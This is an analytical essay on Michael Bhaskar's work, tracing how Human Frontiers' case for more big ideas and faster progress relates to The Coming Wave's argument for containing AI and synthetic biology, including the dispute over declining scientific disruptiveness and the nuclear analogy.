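# Michael Bhaskar on technological progress and its dangers, from Human Frontiers to The Coming Wave

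## Who Bhaskar is and what Human Frontiers argued

Michael Bhaskar is a British writer and publisher. He co-founded Canelo, a digital publishing company, and wrote *The Content Machine* and *Curation* before he began writing about the history and future of technology. For two years he was consultant writer in residence at DeepMind, the AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. His time there influences his view of AI. He has compared DeepMind to Bell Labs, the telephone company laboratory that produced the transistor, and his favourite examples of what AI can do for science come from DeepMind's work.

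Two of his books concern technological progress as a whole. *Human Frontiers* (2021) argues that the world produces too few big ideas and that AI could help revive discovery. *The Coming Wave* (2023), which he wrote with the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, argues that societies must contain AI and synthetic biology (the design or redesign of organisms). The first book seems to call for more of what the second warns about. Whether it does depends on what Bhaskar meant by a big idea and why he thought there were too few.

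### What counts as a big idea

Bhaskar (2021) divides *Human Frontiers* into "Big Ideas Today" and "Big Ideas Tomorrow", which roughly cover the slowdown and the possible recovery. For him, a big idea changes what people can do, know or make at the limit of current achievement. He calls that limit the human frontier, and it can be technological, scientific or artistic.

In a summary of *Human Frontiers* for the Next Big Idea Club, Bhaskar gives two ways to recognise a big idea. Researchers can estimate the influence of every patent and pick out the top 1 or 5 per cent. The other sign is psychological shock, which many people felt when Darwin's theory of natural selection overturned their picture of the world. In a 2022 podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Bhaskar on Big Ideas and the Great Stagnation*, he added that high citation counts are necessary for a big idea but not sufficient.

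In his account, every such idea passes through three stages. Somebody conceives it, usually by combining older ideas in a new way, and then somebody executes it by writing the paper or building the prototype. Finally, the idea gains what he calls purchase, when people take it up widely enough for it to change something. His example is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The notion of innate rights had circulated since at least the Enlightenment, but it gained purchase only after the Second World War, when a United Nations committee under Eleanor Roosevelt turned it into a text and member states adopted it.

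An idea must reach the third stage, purchase, to qualify, so a country could produce many clever papers and still stagnate. The definition also biases the comparison against the present, because recent ideas have had less time to spread than those of 1920.

### The evidence for a slowdown

The economist Tyler Cowen coined the term Great Stagnation for the slowdown of growth and innovation in rich countries since about 1970. Bhaskar extends the term to science, politics and culture. He told Hear This Idea that he wanted to bring together complaints that economists, technologists, anthropologists and philosophers had been making separately.

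Bhaskar starts with economic growth, which was faster in the most developed economies in the middle of the twentieth century than it is now. Their productivity growth has slowed too. New technology usually drives productivity, so he infers that either fewer major technologies are arriving or those that do are not being widely adopted. His most vivid example is transport. Within about a lifetime, people went from walking and riding horses to driving cars, flying aeroplanes and landing on the moon. Since then, the same kinds of vehicle have become safer, cleaner and more efficient, but no new kind has appeared.

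Energy follows a similar course. Bhaskar borrows the "Adams curve" from the writer J. Storrs Hall. It describes a steady rise in energy use per person in rich countries, which flattened around the 1970s. Had the rise continued, people there would have about 30 times as much energy as they do. Bhaskar cautions that although cheap energy would make flying cars easier, a shortage of it hardly explains slow progress in pharmaceuticals.

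In a November 2021 essay for The Spectator, Bhaskar went back to *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book in which the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener expected 90 to 95 per cent of their "very likely" innovations to appear. Home computers and organ transplants did appear, but weather control, a permanent lunar base and a reliable way of reversing ageing did not. Old forecasts are a rougher kind of evidence, because failed predictions may show only that the forecasters were too hopeful.

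Bhaskar reports no increase in the rate at which patent offices create new classes, which they do when an invention fits none of the existing ones. He also observes that papers with more than a hundred authors have become more common and that grant recipients in many fields are getting older. He concedes that the ageing may matter less than it seems, since senior scientists often pass their grants on to younger ones, but he suspects that people with less reputation to defend are more likely to overturn a field.

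His evidence on culture and politics is more impressionistic, resting on a well-read observer's judgement without any counts. Stravinsky's *Rite of Spring* caused a riot at its Paris premiere, and Bhaskar cannot imagine any new musical form doing so today; he thinks most current music could have come out twenty years ago. In politics, he accepts Francis Fukuyama's argument that nobody is inventing new ideologies to rival liberal democracy. He makes a large exception for digital technology, and in the Spectator essay he allows that plenty of evidence contradicts the stagnation thesis, citing the speed of COVID-19 vaccine development.

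### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The study Bhaskar leans on most does have numbers. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, began from a simple identity in growth theory:

growth = effective number of researchers × research productivity

If growth holds steady while the number of researchers rises, research productivity, or growth per researcher, must be falling. The economists applied this reasoning to various industries, products and firms. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Keeping up that doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so each researcher contributed about an eighteenth as much as one had then.

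Nintil, a blog on the economics of science, points out that the method assumes, as the optimists do, that progress continues, and measures what each year of it requires, for example in research spending. Boeing and Hünermund later applied the same method outside the United States and got the same result. Matt Clancy, in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, also finds that the effort behind each technological improvement is rising in a range of fields. Bhaskar was well into his research when the original paper appeared, and he told Hear This Idea that it gave him a fully worked-out example of his thesis.

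The study supports one half of that thesis better than the other. It shows that progress has become more expensive, but it does not count breakthroughs. A denser chip is an incremental gain, which Bhaskar would not call a big idea, and although costs are rising along established lines of research, somebody could still open a cheap new line tomorrow.

### The dispute over disruptive science

Two years after *Human Frontiers*, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk tried something closer to a count. In *Nature* in 2023 they reported that papers and patents had become steadily less disruptive since the middle of the twentieth century, using some 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. Their measure, the CD index, depends on how later authors cite a work. Take everything published in the five years after it, and let F be the number of later works that cite it but none of its references,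 B the number that cite both, and R the number that cite its references but not the work itself. Then:

CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

A score near 1 means that later authors cite the new work but not the sources it built on. A score near −1 means that they cite both, as they would if the new work extended existing knowledge.

Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found that if a database records no references for a paper, B and R are both zero, and a single citation gives the paper a perfect 1. A bug in the plotting software had left 972,161 papers with that score out of the published charts, although they still counted in the averages. When Holst and colleagues removed them, the decline for papers almost vanished and the decline for patents shrank. They then checked 100 papers and 100 patents recorded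 as having no references, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have them. They interpret the downward curve as a result of better record-keeping.

In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) replied using their critics' own database. Average disruptiveness fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010, even without the zero-reference papers. They also showed that the critics' data included at least 2.8 million editorials, obituaries and similar items, along with *For Dummies* guides and Dr. Seuss books, which nobody would expect to cite anything. Of the 100 papers the critics sampled, 48 were also in Web of Science, the database behind the original result, which had properly recorded the references for 45 of them.

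Part of this dispute is about the size of the decline. With the critics' own statistical adjustment, Park and colleagues still found a fall of 0.082 on an index that runs from −1 to 1. Scores are so tightly bunched that a rise of that size would move a median paper to the 93rd percentile, though the fall looks slight on a chart. The decline seems to remain after the bad records are removed.

Wu, Wu and colleagues have since gathered 105 studies of the question in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), and most report a decline. The collection is hardly neutral, because the team includes all three people who wrote the *Nature* paper and found the studies by following citations to four articles that developed or popularised the measure. But some of the studies don't use citations. One analysed the text of US patents and found that average disruptive potential had fallen to about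 a quarter of its peak by 2010. Two others, which bear on Bhaskar's claims about culture, found declines using the audio of Brazilian forró music and images of Japanese woodblock prints, though two genres are a small sample of the arts. There are also exceptions, such as AI research papers, which became more disruptive after 2014.

A more basic objection is that the index may not measure innovation. Cui and colleagues used it in an article in *Science* to argue that scientists become less disruptive as their careers lengthen, which is also what Bhaskar suspects about older researchers. Larrègue and Gingras (2026) responded in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*. They reworked the article's data and found that the two most "disruptive" countries were Iraq, where 57.5 per cent of papers had positive scores, and Nigeria, with 56 per cent. India came 26th, with 34.3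 per cent, and China 66th, with 26.9 per cent.

High scores went mostly to small or poorly funded research systems, whose authors may simply cite differently. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) questions other evidence in *Nature*, attributing the reported fall in unusual combinations of references partly to a shifting benchmark. It accepts, however, that the decline in disruption may have a real mechanism behind it.

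A modest result in the inventory by Wu and colleagues is the most telling for Bhaskar's argument. In a study of 41 million papers, the share with positive disruption scores fell from nearly 50 per cent in 1965 to under 20 per cent in 2020, but the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about level. This fits Bhaskar's own observation about patent classes and the findings of Bloom and colleagues. If the index measures anything close to big ideas, the world gets about as many as before but works far harder for them. There is good evidence that big ideas now take more effort to find, but not that there are fewer of them.

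### Two kinds of cause

Bhaskar thinks stagnation has many causes, which he sorts into two groups. The first comes from the structure of knowledge. The economist Charles Jones, a co-author of the Bloom study, compares research to fishing in a lake, where people catch the easy fish first and need better rods for the rest. Bhaskar adds the burden of knowledge, meaning that each advance gives newcomers more to learn before they reach the frontier. He reckons a researcher now needs almost 15 years before they can credibly ask for a grant. Researchers also work on narrower parts of the frontier, which leaves a specialist in one molecule badly placed to come up with a theory as broad as natural selection.

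Bhaskar suspects that the human brain has limits too, though he holds this view tentatively and knows that the physicist David Deutsch disagrees. His interviewer on Hear This Idea argued Deutsch's side, saying that people already extend their senses and memory with instruments and that a mind may resemble a computer that can run any program given enough time.

The other causes are institutional. Companies want safe returns, and inventors capture only a small part of the value their ideas create for others. Universities reward citations, which are easiest to get for work close to established topics. Society also tolerates less risk than it once did. Bhaskar says that roughly the first 15 liver transplant patients died, and that regulators today would have stopped such a trial much earlier. Corporate laboratories with the freedom of Bell Labs survive mainly in the technology industry.

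The interviewer pointed out that inventors have always captured little of the value of their ideas, so this can explain a low supply of ideas but not a falling one. Bhaskar replied that firms and universities used to face much looser accounting, and that constant measurement against narrow targets is new. That is plausible, but he offered no data for it. James Evans, a University of Chicago researcher who studies how science works, gives the institutional explanation some independent support. On the university's podcast *Big Brains*, he argued that scientists protect their careers by staying close to what their peers are doing, and that the sheer number of new papers drives them to cite the same few works.

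The two groups need different remedies. Grant lotteries and longer funding, both of which Bhaskar favours, could make timid institutions more willing to take risks, but they would not replenish the supply of easy discoveries.

### Why he expected a revival

He looked to new tools for that, above all AI. His leading example in 2021 was AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shape into which a protein folds, which biologists had been trying to do for 50 years. He also pointed to DeepMind's work with mathematicians, in which machine learning helped to suggest new results. His third example is the most relevant to the burden of knowledge. Researchers trained an algorithm on about 3 million materials-science papers, more than any person could read. It recovered the structure of the periodic table without being given it, and when they trained it only on older papers, it predicted materials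 that scientists later developed.

In all three cases, AI helped with problems that people had already framed. This is fair evidence that AI can improve work on known problems, but weaker evidence that it can open up new areas of research. Bhaskar placed AI in a wider toolkit with synthetic biology, gene editing, nanotechnology and virtual reality, and he called these tools big ideas in their own right.

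His other reason for hope was the Great Convergence. Frontier research used to happen in a few places at a time, but growth and the internet have now spread the capacity for it across much of the world. Combined with the new tools, this could produce a Great Acceleration, a revival strong enough to overcome both the harder problems and the cautious institutions. He thought this was likely within 20 or 30 years. He said in 2022 that not every big idea is benign, but he judged them welcome on balance.

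Reviewers liked the book's subject more than Bhaskar's treatment of it. Publishers Weekly's 2021 review called *Human Frontiers* an "uneven survey", "meandering and alarmist" about the future, and concluded that "his plaint doesn't satisfy". The American publisher's page quotes only the kinder opening of that sentence, about Bhaskar's undeniable passion, beside praise from *The Guardian* for a "reassuringly positive and often witty guide". The Critic found the book entertaining but titled its review "Big questions, muddled answers" and complained that the book stayed one level below its supposed subject.

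## What The Coming Wave argues, and whose argument it is

Bhaskar's next book, *The Coming Wave*, was an international bestseller, but much of its argument may be Mustafa Suleyman's. The title page reads "Mustafa Suleyman with Michael Bhaskar", wording that publishers often use when a professional writer helps a public figure, though the two men share the copyright. Suleyman is the book's first-person narrator. He recalls co-founding DeepMind in 2010 and says he had been making the argument in private for a decade. An AI wrote the short prologue.

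The project was at first publicly Suleyman's alone. The Bookseller's *Bodley Head pre-empts landmark technology warning from co-founder of Google's DeepMind*, a trade report of the original British deal, gives the title as *Containment is Not Possible* and names no other author. But Bhaskar says "we" when he talks about the book. In a December 2023 podcast for the asset manager Schroders, he described research and long discussions that the two had shared, but did not say who had drafted what. He also said that since they started writing, AI had risen up the political agenda in a way he would not have believed "two years ago", so the work may date back to about late 2021, soon after *Human Frontiers* came out.

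Individual ideas are no easier to attribute to one author. In a summary of the book for the Next Big Idea Club, signed by both men, Bhaskar and Suleyman write that "we have proposed a modern Turing test" for AI. In *Mustafa Suleyman on getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI* (2023), an interview with Rob Wiblin of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Suleyman calls it "my Modern Turing Test". Reviewers have mostly credited Suleyman. Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs (2024), in *AI's Wave*, describe Bhaskar's part as "assistance". The Bookseller's article on a planned sequel, *The Bodley Head signs new book by Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman*, describes Bhaskar as Suleyman's "writing partner".

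Bhaskar shares responsibility for the whole argument of The Coming Wave, since he put his name to it and has defended it in public. But only his interviews show which parts he would argue for by himself.

### Why technologies spread

Suleyman and Bhaskar begin by observing that almost every foundational technology in history, from pickaxes to planes, has become cheaper and easier to use and has then spread widely. They call this spread a wave when it centres on a new general-purpose technology, one with uses across the whole economy.

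A technology can fail because it doesn't work, as when an engine won't start, or it can work perfectly and still leave a society worse off. The Coming Wave warns of the second kind of failure. Containment, which is meant to guard against it, is the ability to monitor, curtail, control and, if need be, close down a technology. The containment problem is that technologies tend to spread widely and have effects nobody can predict or control.

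In the history told in *The Coming Wave*, societies rarely refuse a technology. A blog post, akos.ma's *Notes about The Coming Wave by Mustafa Suleyman*, quotes one example, the Ottoman Empire's attempt to ban the printing press, which the sultan considered an alien, Western innovation. Bhaskar told Schroders that the number of technologies anybody has ever contained is "minimal", and that even the handling of nuclear weapons, the most obvious case, gives plenty of reason to be frightened.

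The pattern holds partly by definition, because people call a technology foundational only once it has spread. Inventions that societies dropped or kept rare are therefore not counted. Mitcham and Fuchs add that professional historians would find the wave metaphor simplistic.

### Four features of the coming wave

Suleyman and Bhaskar put AI and synthetic biology at the centre of the new wave because they think everything in the human world depends on either intelligence or living things. Robotics and quantum computing are developing alongside these two fields, and progress in one field speeds up the others. Four features make these technologies harder to contain than earlier ones.

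The first is asymmetry, meaning that a few people can have effects on a scale once reserved for states. Shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic, Suleyman attended a university seminar on technology risks. A professor said that machines for printing DNA now cost a few tens of thousands of dollars and fitted on a bench in a garage. The professor added that somebody with graduate-level training in biology could soon make a pathogen deadlier than any in nature, and that a single person probably already had "the capacity to kill a billion people". Suleyman names neither the professor nor the university. Others at the seminar objected that such diseases must be difficult to create. In the opening chapter, Suleyman treats this objection as denial and does not answer it there.

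Bhaskar's own recent example is hacking. On *Talking Research* (2026), a podcast from the Edinburgh investment manager Walter Scott, he discussed Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had given only to selected organisations. He recalled that one of them, whose name he had forgotten, had released ten times as many bug fixes in a month as before. This evidence is second-hand and comes from defenders, but an attacker could use the same skill to look for unfixed flaws.

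Hyper-evolution is the speed at which the technologies improve. Bhaskar and Suleyman write that within a few years, AI models grew from hundreds of millions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to trillions. The cost of reading DNA also fell sharply. A new generation of such tools may be in use before a regulator's rules for the previous one take effect.

Omni-use means that the same tool can serve almost any purpose. An AI that answers email could also help run a hospital or plan an invasion. A government can ban a dangerous chemical and lose little, but banning a general tool would also remove its benefits. Electricity was just as general, so omni-use alone does not make the wave new.

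The fourth feature, autonomy, is the ability to act without a person directing each step. Suleyman and Bhaskar expected that within two to five years of 2023, AI would reach a stage they call artificial capable intelligence, between chatbots and AI that can do everything a human can. Their modern Turing test for it is whether an AI can make a million dollars on the internet by itself. Bhaskar told Walter Scott in August 2026 that the age of AI agents, which carry out whole tasks, had probably arrived about six months earlier, within that range. His most alarming example, from the Schroders podcast, is that if AIs controlled national arsenals, nobody might ever be able to work out what had triggered a strike.

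### Incentives and weakened states

National rivalry, profit and an open research culture all push the wave forward. Bhaskar told Schroders that if the United States held back, China would lead, and that if China held back, somebody else would step in. He said only five to ten organisations at the time could build a leading AI model from scratch, but within months others were recreating such models and releasing them for anyone to use. A few states had also controlled the most advanced nuclear technology, but nobody had published it for the world to copy.

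Containment falls mainly to nation-states. Suleyman and Bhaskar describe a "grand bargain" in which citizens accept the state's monopoly on force and expect order and public services in return. The wave strains this bargain through new forms of violence, misinformation, lost jobs and catastrophic accidents. It also gives more power to giant companies and authoritarian governments while helping small groups live outside the state's reach. Bhaskar admits that these two trends are "essentially a contradiction" but thinks both will happen at once.

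Speaking for himself, he has speculated further about jobs. He told Schroders that if AI can never replace the roles of 10 per cent of an organisation's staff, the other 90 per cent of roles could gradually disappear over about 20 years, which is too fast for society to adapt. He was only supposing the 10 per cent, and thought the figure might be as low as 1 per cent.

The emphasis on the state seems to be Suleyman's, and he chose it partly to persuade. He told 80,000 Hours that national security officials take misuse seriously, whereas talk of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) had made many policymakers stop listening. Bhaskar also says he and Suleyman were careful not to extend the book's argument to superintelligence.

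### The dilemma

*The Coming Wave* describes a dilemma in which both new technologies and their absence could lead to catastrophe or dystopia. If access to the technologies stays open, somebody may eventually cause a catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic. A government determined to rule that out would have to watch everyone who might use them, and could end up running a surveillance state. Suleyman and Bhaskar doubt that countries or companies would accept a ban, given the money and power at stake. They think a successful ban would be dangerous too, because stagnant societies tend to collapse, a claim that recalls *Human Frontiers*. They hope for a "narrow path" between openness and closure.

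The opening chapter moves rather quickly from possible disaster to probable disaster. Suleyman first says that the likelihood of each catastrophe may be small, and then that powerful technology leads "sooner or later" to catastrophe or dystopia. He connects the two claims through his belief that risks accumulate as technology gets cheaper and more powerful. Small risks can add up. A constant 1 per cent chance each year comes to about 40 per cent over fifty years. But the chapter gives no such figures, and its conclusion also depends on defences failing to keep pace. Bhaskar gave some reason to think they might keep pace when he suggested to Schroders that new tools could help people spot an engineered virus and produce vaccines "incredibly quickly".

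### Pessimism aversion

Suleyman thinks so few people act on these warnings because of pessimism aversion, the tendency, especially among elites, to ignore or play down accounts of the future that seem too negative. A few years after founding DeepMind, he told a dozen leading technology founders and executives that AI threatened privacy and jobs. His last slide showed the townspeople of *The Simpsons* carrying clubs and torches, and he told the room that the pitchforks were coming for them. They replied that economic indicators showed no sign of this and that AI would create new jobs. Suleyman admits that after the seminar on pathogens, he went out to dinner with everyone else and chatted as usual.

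Anyone who has sat through such a meeting will probably recognise the temptation. But the idea explains only why people might reject a true warning, and they would be right to reject a false one. The executives asked for evidence, which was reasonable whatever their motives. Suleyman does list the main objections, including that change is slower and institutions sturdier than he thinks, and invites readers to refute him.

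Politicians fit the theory less well. In December 2023, Bhaskar said that governments had responded to AI far more strongly than he had expected, citing President Biden's executive order and an international summit. He counted the response as a reason for optimism.

### Ten steps toward containment

Suleyman and Bhaskar picture their programme as ten concentric layers, running outwards from code and DNA to international treaties and public opinion.

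The innermost layers deal with the technology itself. The authors want an "Apollo program" for AI safety and biosafety, and audits to check that safety measures work. They would also use choke points, places in the supply chain where a few companies control something that everyone needs, such as advanced computer hardware. Export controls at these points could slow the wave for a while and give regulators time to catch up. Speaking for himself, Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that the law should require developers to disclose the size of their latest models and should stop models from coaching people to make weapons. He also wanted AI kept out of elections.

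The next two steps are that critics should help build the technology, because Suleyman thinks articles and theoretical frameworks achieve little, and that companies should be structured to pursue a public purpose as well as profit. Governments should build technology themselves as well as license and monitor what others build, and then negotiate treaties comparable to those on nuclear weapons.

Beyond government action, the plan calls for a culture in which developers openly admit failures and for a popular movement to demand controls. The last step is coherence, so that all these measures support one another.

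Mitcham and Fuchs find much of this "deeply naive and unrealistic". They argue that a moon landing was a daunting engineering problem, but AI safety is more like poverty, which such engineering could not end. They also ask who must do all this, since the book's "we" shifts between its authors, the industry, the West and humanity. Suleyman concedes in the book that no such "we" exists yet and proposes to build one.

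Bhaskar answers such doubts with a more modest view of containment. He told Schroders that the world would neither agree on a single set of human values for AI nor pause its development. He compared containment to a puzzle in which people work on different pieces that, with luck, add up to something meaningful. This is easier to believe than a grand programme, but weaker than the book's own definition of containment, which includes the power to shut down a technology.

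### Impossible, necessary and already under construction

The first chapter is titled "Containment Is Not Possible" and the thirteenth "Containment Must Be Possible". Mitcham and Fuchs estimate that three-quarters of the book supports the first claim. Suleyman answers in the text that a contradictory view is the most honest one. Bhaskar told Schroders that "saying containment is not possible is a provocation", and that he and Suleyman meant it to show how hard containment would be. He added that containment must be possible if people are to have any optimism.

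That explains the titles, but containment can be necessary without being achievable. As evidence that it is achievable, Bhaskar pointed to the limited number of nuclear weapons and to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals damaging the ozone layer. But earlier in the same conversation he had said that AI would never be contained as nuclear technology was, so the treaty is his main evidence. It covered a narrow class of chemicals, whereas AI, according to the book, has almost unlimited uses.

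Worley, a US Air Force captain who reviewed the book, found it "overly alarmist" and short of detail on synthetic biology. The table of contents partly supports his point about biology, since the main chapter on AI runs 28 pages and the one on the technology of life runs 13. Suleyman rejects the choice between optimism and pessimism and says he is only describing the facts as he sees them. Bhaskar calls himself more optimistic than not, "with serious caveats".

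A more personal objection came from listeners to 80,000 Hours. When the book appeared, Suleyman was running another AI company, Inflection, which was building one of the world's largest supercomputers. It might soon train a model with 10 to 100 times the computing power used for GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Wiblin asked whether Suleyman was helping to speed up the AI race even though he wanted to gain time.

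Suleyman answered that the main danger to states came from the spread of powerful models, and that training one at that scale was not dangerous in itself. He said incentives were so strong that others would build such models with or without him. By taking part, he argued, he could influence the rules, as he had when Inflection and six other companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. He promised to step back from certain capabilities, such as AI that improves itself, when necessary.

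A reader replied beneath the published interview that selling access to a model also spreads its power, even if the company keeps the model private. The reader added that, with only a handful of companies in the race, a chief executive could at least try to negotiate a slowdown. Every competitor could also make Suleyman's point about incentives, and if they all act on it, the race continues. His claim that builders have influence that outside critics lack is stronger, although being a builder also gives him a commercial reason to keep building.

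The objection now applies to Bhaskar too, since he leads the Futures team at Microsoft AI, where Suleyman also works. He told Walter Scott that he is "pro AI" but regards its risks, including existential ones, as real. He said people should build superintelligence only because it improves human lives, and "if we can't be sure of that, we should reject it". That test is stricter than the one Suleyman offered in 2023. Bhaskar proposed it while describing his employer as a laboratory "aiming for the absolute state of the art".

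## How Bhaskar connected the two arguments

Bhaskar was already thinking about how to control technology while he was still promoting *Human Frontiers*. In an interview that Hear This Idea released in February 2022, he said he was just starting a project on the governance of technology "to avoid long term bad outcomes". He did not mention a title or a collaborator, but the project was probably *The Coming Wave*. That book covers the same subject, and his later remarks suggest that he and Suleyman began work on it in about late 2021.

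His research for the project had left him irritated with the common reassurance that because we created technology, we can ultimately control it. He called this ridiculous, because "who is the 'we'?" Humanity does not act as a single agent, and people have different incentives and often work against each other. He thought one big challenge was to create a "we" that could take on the problem. Mitcham and Fuchs later raised much the same objection to *The Coming Wave*, apparently unaware that Bhaskar had already made it.

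### The exchange on risk

Near the end of the interview, the host raised a difficulty with *Human Frontiers* by asking whether faster progress across the board was good at all. He took a longtermist view, which gives great weight to people who will live in the far future. On that view, where civilisation is heading matters more than whether it gets there a few decades sooner. Faster progress would also bring dangerous discoveries sooner and put them within reach of less trustworthy people.

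Bhaskar said the question had kept "revolving at the back of my mind", and he started by conceding that big ideas aren't innately good. He had spent part of the interview admiring how quickly nuclear technology developed, but it also gave humanity the means to destroy itself. He mentioned the complaint that Silicon Valley has produced many big ideas without taking responsibility for the consequences. The concession is hard to dispute, since he defines a big idea by how much it changes. It also means that a shortage of big ideas isn't bad in itself, so he needed another reason to regret it.

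His reason was that big ideas are welcome on net, because civilisation rests on them and people would have none of the good things in their lives without them. This is plausible as a judgement on the past, but the host had asked whether it would be good to have the next ideas sooner. Somebody can be grateful for vaccines and still want engineered pathogens to arrive as late as possible. A good record so far also doesn't rule out one idea harmful enough to outweigh all the rest.

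Bhaskar then said he thought stagnation was a worse risk than progress, because "every civilization that basically has stagnated in the past has collapsed". He gave no examples. His other two points don't depend on that claim. Societies face natural and human-made dangers that they may need new tools to survive, and rich countries can't realistically tell people in India that they can never live as Europeans and Americans have for fifty years. The Indian example is mostly about catching up with rich countries, though, and Bhaskar had said earlier in the conversation that the extra energy this would require could perhaps come from renewables, which already exist.

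He also borrowed an image from the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who compares industrial development to a roller coaster that is worse to get off than to stay on. The comparison gives a reason to continue development, though not to speed it up, and is very close to the dilemma in *The Coming Wave*.

Bhaskar's next point was that a richer society has more resources for managing the problems it creates. In the same exchange, one host cited a paper by Leopold Aschenbrenner on how growth and existential risk interact, and the other suggested that growth gives people more reason to cooperate than to fight over what they have. But somebody has to decide to spend those resources on safety, and Bhaskar had said at the start of the interview that humanity has no such decision-maker. Rival governments and companies could just as easily spend the money on getting ahead of one another.

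Finally, Bhaskar turned to the lack of a decision-maker. He expected many of this century's big ideas to be ways of dealing with earlier ones, and his main example of an earlier one was AI. He didn't think anyone really knew how to govern AI, and he thought doing so would take a big idea in politics, law and ethical philosophy.

If Bhaskar is right about stagnation, relying on politics for remedies is alarming. Politics is one of the fields in which he thinks new ideas have dried up, whereas AI comes out of digital technology, which he treats as the great exception. The dangers would therefore come from a fast-moving field and the remedies from a slow one. His favourite political success, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, shows that governments from clashing traditions can agree on a text and so become something like a "we". But they agreed only to a declaration, and by his own rough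 count it took 250 years and a world war to get there.

Bhaskar said that managing big ideas was almost as much of a problem as producing them, but admitted that in *Human Frontiers* "I just didn't even really go there". He saw it as work for places like the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that studied threats to human survival. The host suggested that funders could at least steer research, for example away from autonomous weapons and towards the governance of AI. This was the most promising way to reconcile the two concerns, but the host went straight on to another question, and Bhaskar never took up the suggestion.

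### Shared phrases and premises

In a Spectator essay published a few months before the interview, Bhaskar wrote of "the great meta-problem of the 21st century", meaning the uncertain course of progress, which seemed to be racing ahead in some areas and stuck in others. In *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman and Bhaskar use the same phrase for the dilemma, in a sentence that begins "I believe", where the "I" is Suleyman. The phrase is unusual enough that coincidence seems unlikely. Bhaskar probably supplied it, although the two men may have been talking by November 2021, in which case it could have come from Suleyman.

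The meaning of the phrase changed between the two texts. In 2021 it referred to the worry that progress might have stalled. By 2023 it referred to a broader worry, which included the earlier one, that both progress and its absence could end in disaster.

The claim about collapse is weaker in the book than in the interview. Bhaskar had applied it to every stagnant civilisation, while the book says that "technologically stagnant societies are historically unstable and prone to collapse". In both, the claim is meant to show that stopping is not a safe choice. Without it, a successful ban on AI would deprive the world of some cures and some economic growth, a serious loss but hardly a catastrophe, and the dilemma would be much weaker. Bhaskar had made this part of the argument under his own name before the book appeared.

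He had also written about the spread of research, and his attitude to it changed although the facts did not. In 2021 he welcomed the Great Convergence because it allowed many more countries to work at the frontier. In *The Coming Wave*, an open and widely distributed research culture is one of the reasons containment is so hard, since "scores of state and non-state actors" will press on whatever regulators do. The book also treats proliferation as a danger, whereas Bhaskar meant it as good news when he told Hear This Idea that a working fusion reactor would probably "proliferate pretty quickly".

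One premise of *The Coming Wave* is hard to reconcile with Bhaskar's earlier views. He and Suleyman describe a "seemingly immutable law" by which foundational technologies become cheaper and spread. But in the interview, Bhaskar said that radical ideas had become harder to conceive and roll out. If he was right, the law has held poorly outside computing for fifty years. AI can still fit the law because it is a digital technology. It is less clear whether synthetic biology does, because Bhaskar counts pharmaceuticals among the industries that have failed to build anything like Bell Labs.

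### Nuclear technology as a worked example

Nuclear technology is the best test of whether the two arguments fit together, because Bhaskar has used it as an example of rapid progress, stagnation, danger and containment.

The story Bhaskar told Hear This Idea begins in 1911, when only a handful of people understood Ernest Rutherford's theory of the structure of the atom. The idea of a chain reaction followed in 1933 and the first bomb test in 1945, and by the mid-1950s nuclear power stations were supplying the grid. Bhaskar treats this as the benchmark for how fast an idea can go from theory to changing the world. Physicists have told him that politicians still fund projects like the Large Hadron Collider partly because they remember the Manhattan Project. He admits that it took the Second World War to bring so much money and talent together.

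Then progress stalled. Bhaskar said that keeping energy use on its old upward curve would have required both nuclear fusion, which has been forecast as 30 years away since the 1950s, and fission reactors small enough to put in a car. No law of physics forbids either. He thought the engineering had proved harder than anyone expected and that nobody had put in the effort it required. The host cited a figure from *Human Frontiers* that the US government has spent about $500 million a year on fusion since 1953, in today's money. He also suggested that ordinary fission might have been enough, and Bhaskar agreed. So part of the problem was that people did not build enough ordinary fission reactors.

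Nuclear weapons are a partial success for containment. Only nine states have them, although many more could build them, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. The Coming Wave defines containment to include the power to monitor, control and close down a technology. Governments can monitor and control nuclear weapons to a fair degree, but they have never managed to close the technology down. Even this record frightens Bhaskar, and he doubts that anyone will do as well with AI.

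These accounts conflict over reactors in cars. *Human Frontiers* counts their absence among the disappointments of the past fifty years. Anybody concerned with containment should be relieved, because such reactors would have put radioactive fuel in millions of ordinary garages, much as the professor at Suleyman's seminar feared that DNA printers would put pathogens there. Governments can keep track of nuclear technology partly because it needs scarce materials and large, expensive plants. Those same features slow its spread as a source of energy, so some of the stagnation that Bhaskar regrets may have been necessary for the containment he wants. In the interview he attributed the stall to engineering and money and did not consider this possibility.

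Fusion supports his argument better. He described it as safer than fission, with fewer waste products, so a new big idea could reduce a danger that an older one created. But ITER, the international fusion reactor under construction in France and the largest attempt to achieve fusion, shows how hard it is for governments to work together. It began with what Bhaskar called a "massive battle" between France and Japan over where to put it, and he said that every participating country has to approve everything. Treaties on AI could be even harder to agree on, because they would ask governments to give something up, whereas the governments behind ITER all want a working reactor.

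### Risk as a virtue and risk as a threat

Bhaskar wrote in The Spectator that "Risk is what makes the future viable." Less than two years later, he co-wrote The Coming Wave, which proposes a programme of audits and licences.

The sentence comes at the end of a passage about failure in research. Bhaskar had in mind the scientist who stakes a career on a theory that turns out to be wrong, or the organisation that backs a project for years and gets nothing. The people who take such risks bear most of the losses. *The Coming Wave* is mainly about technologies that work and then harm people who never agreed to the risk. A person can consistently want more of the first kind of risk and less of the second.

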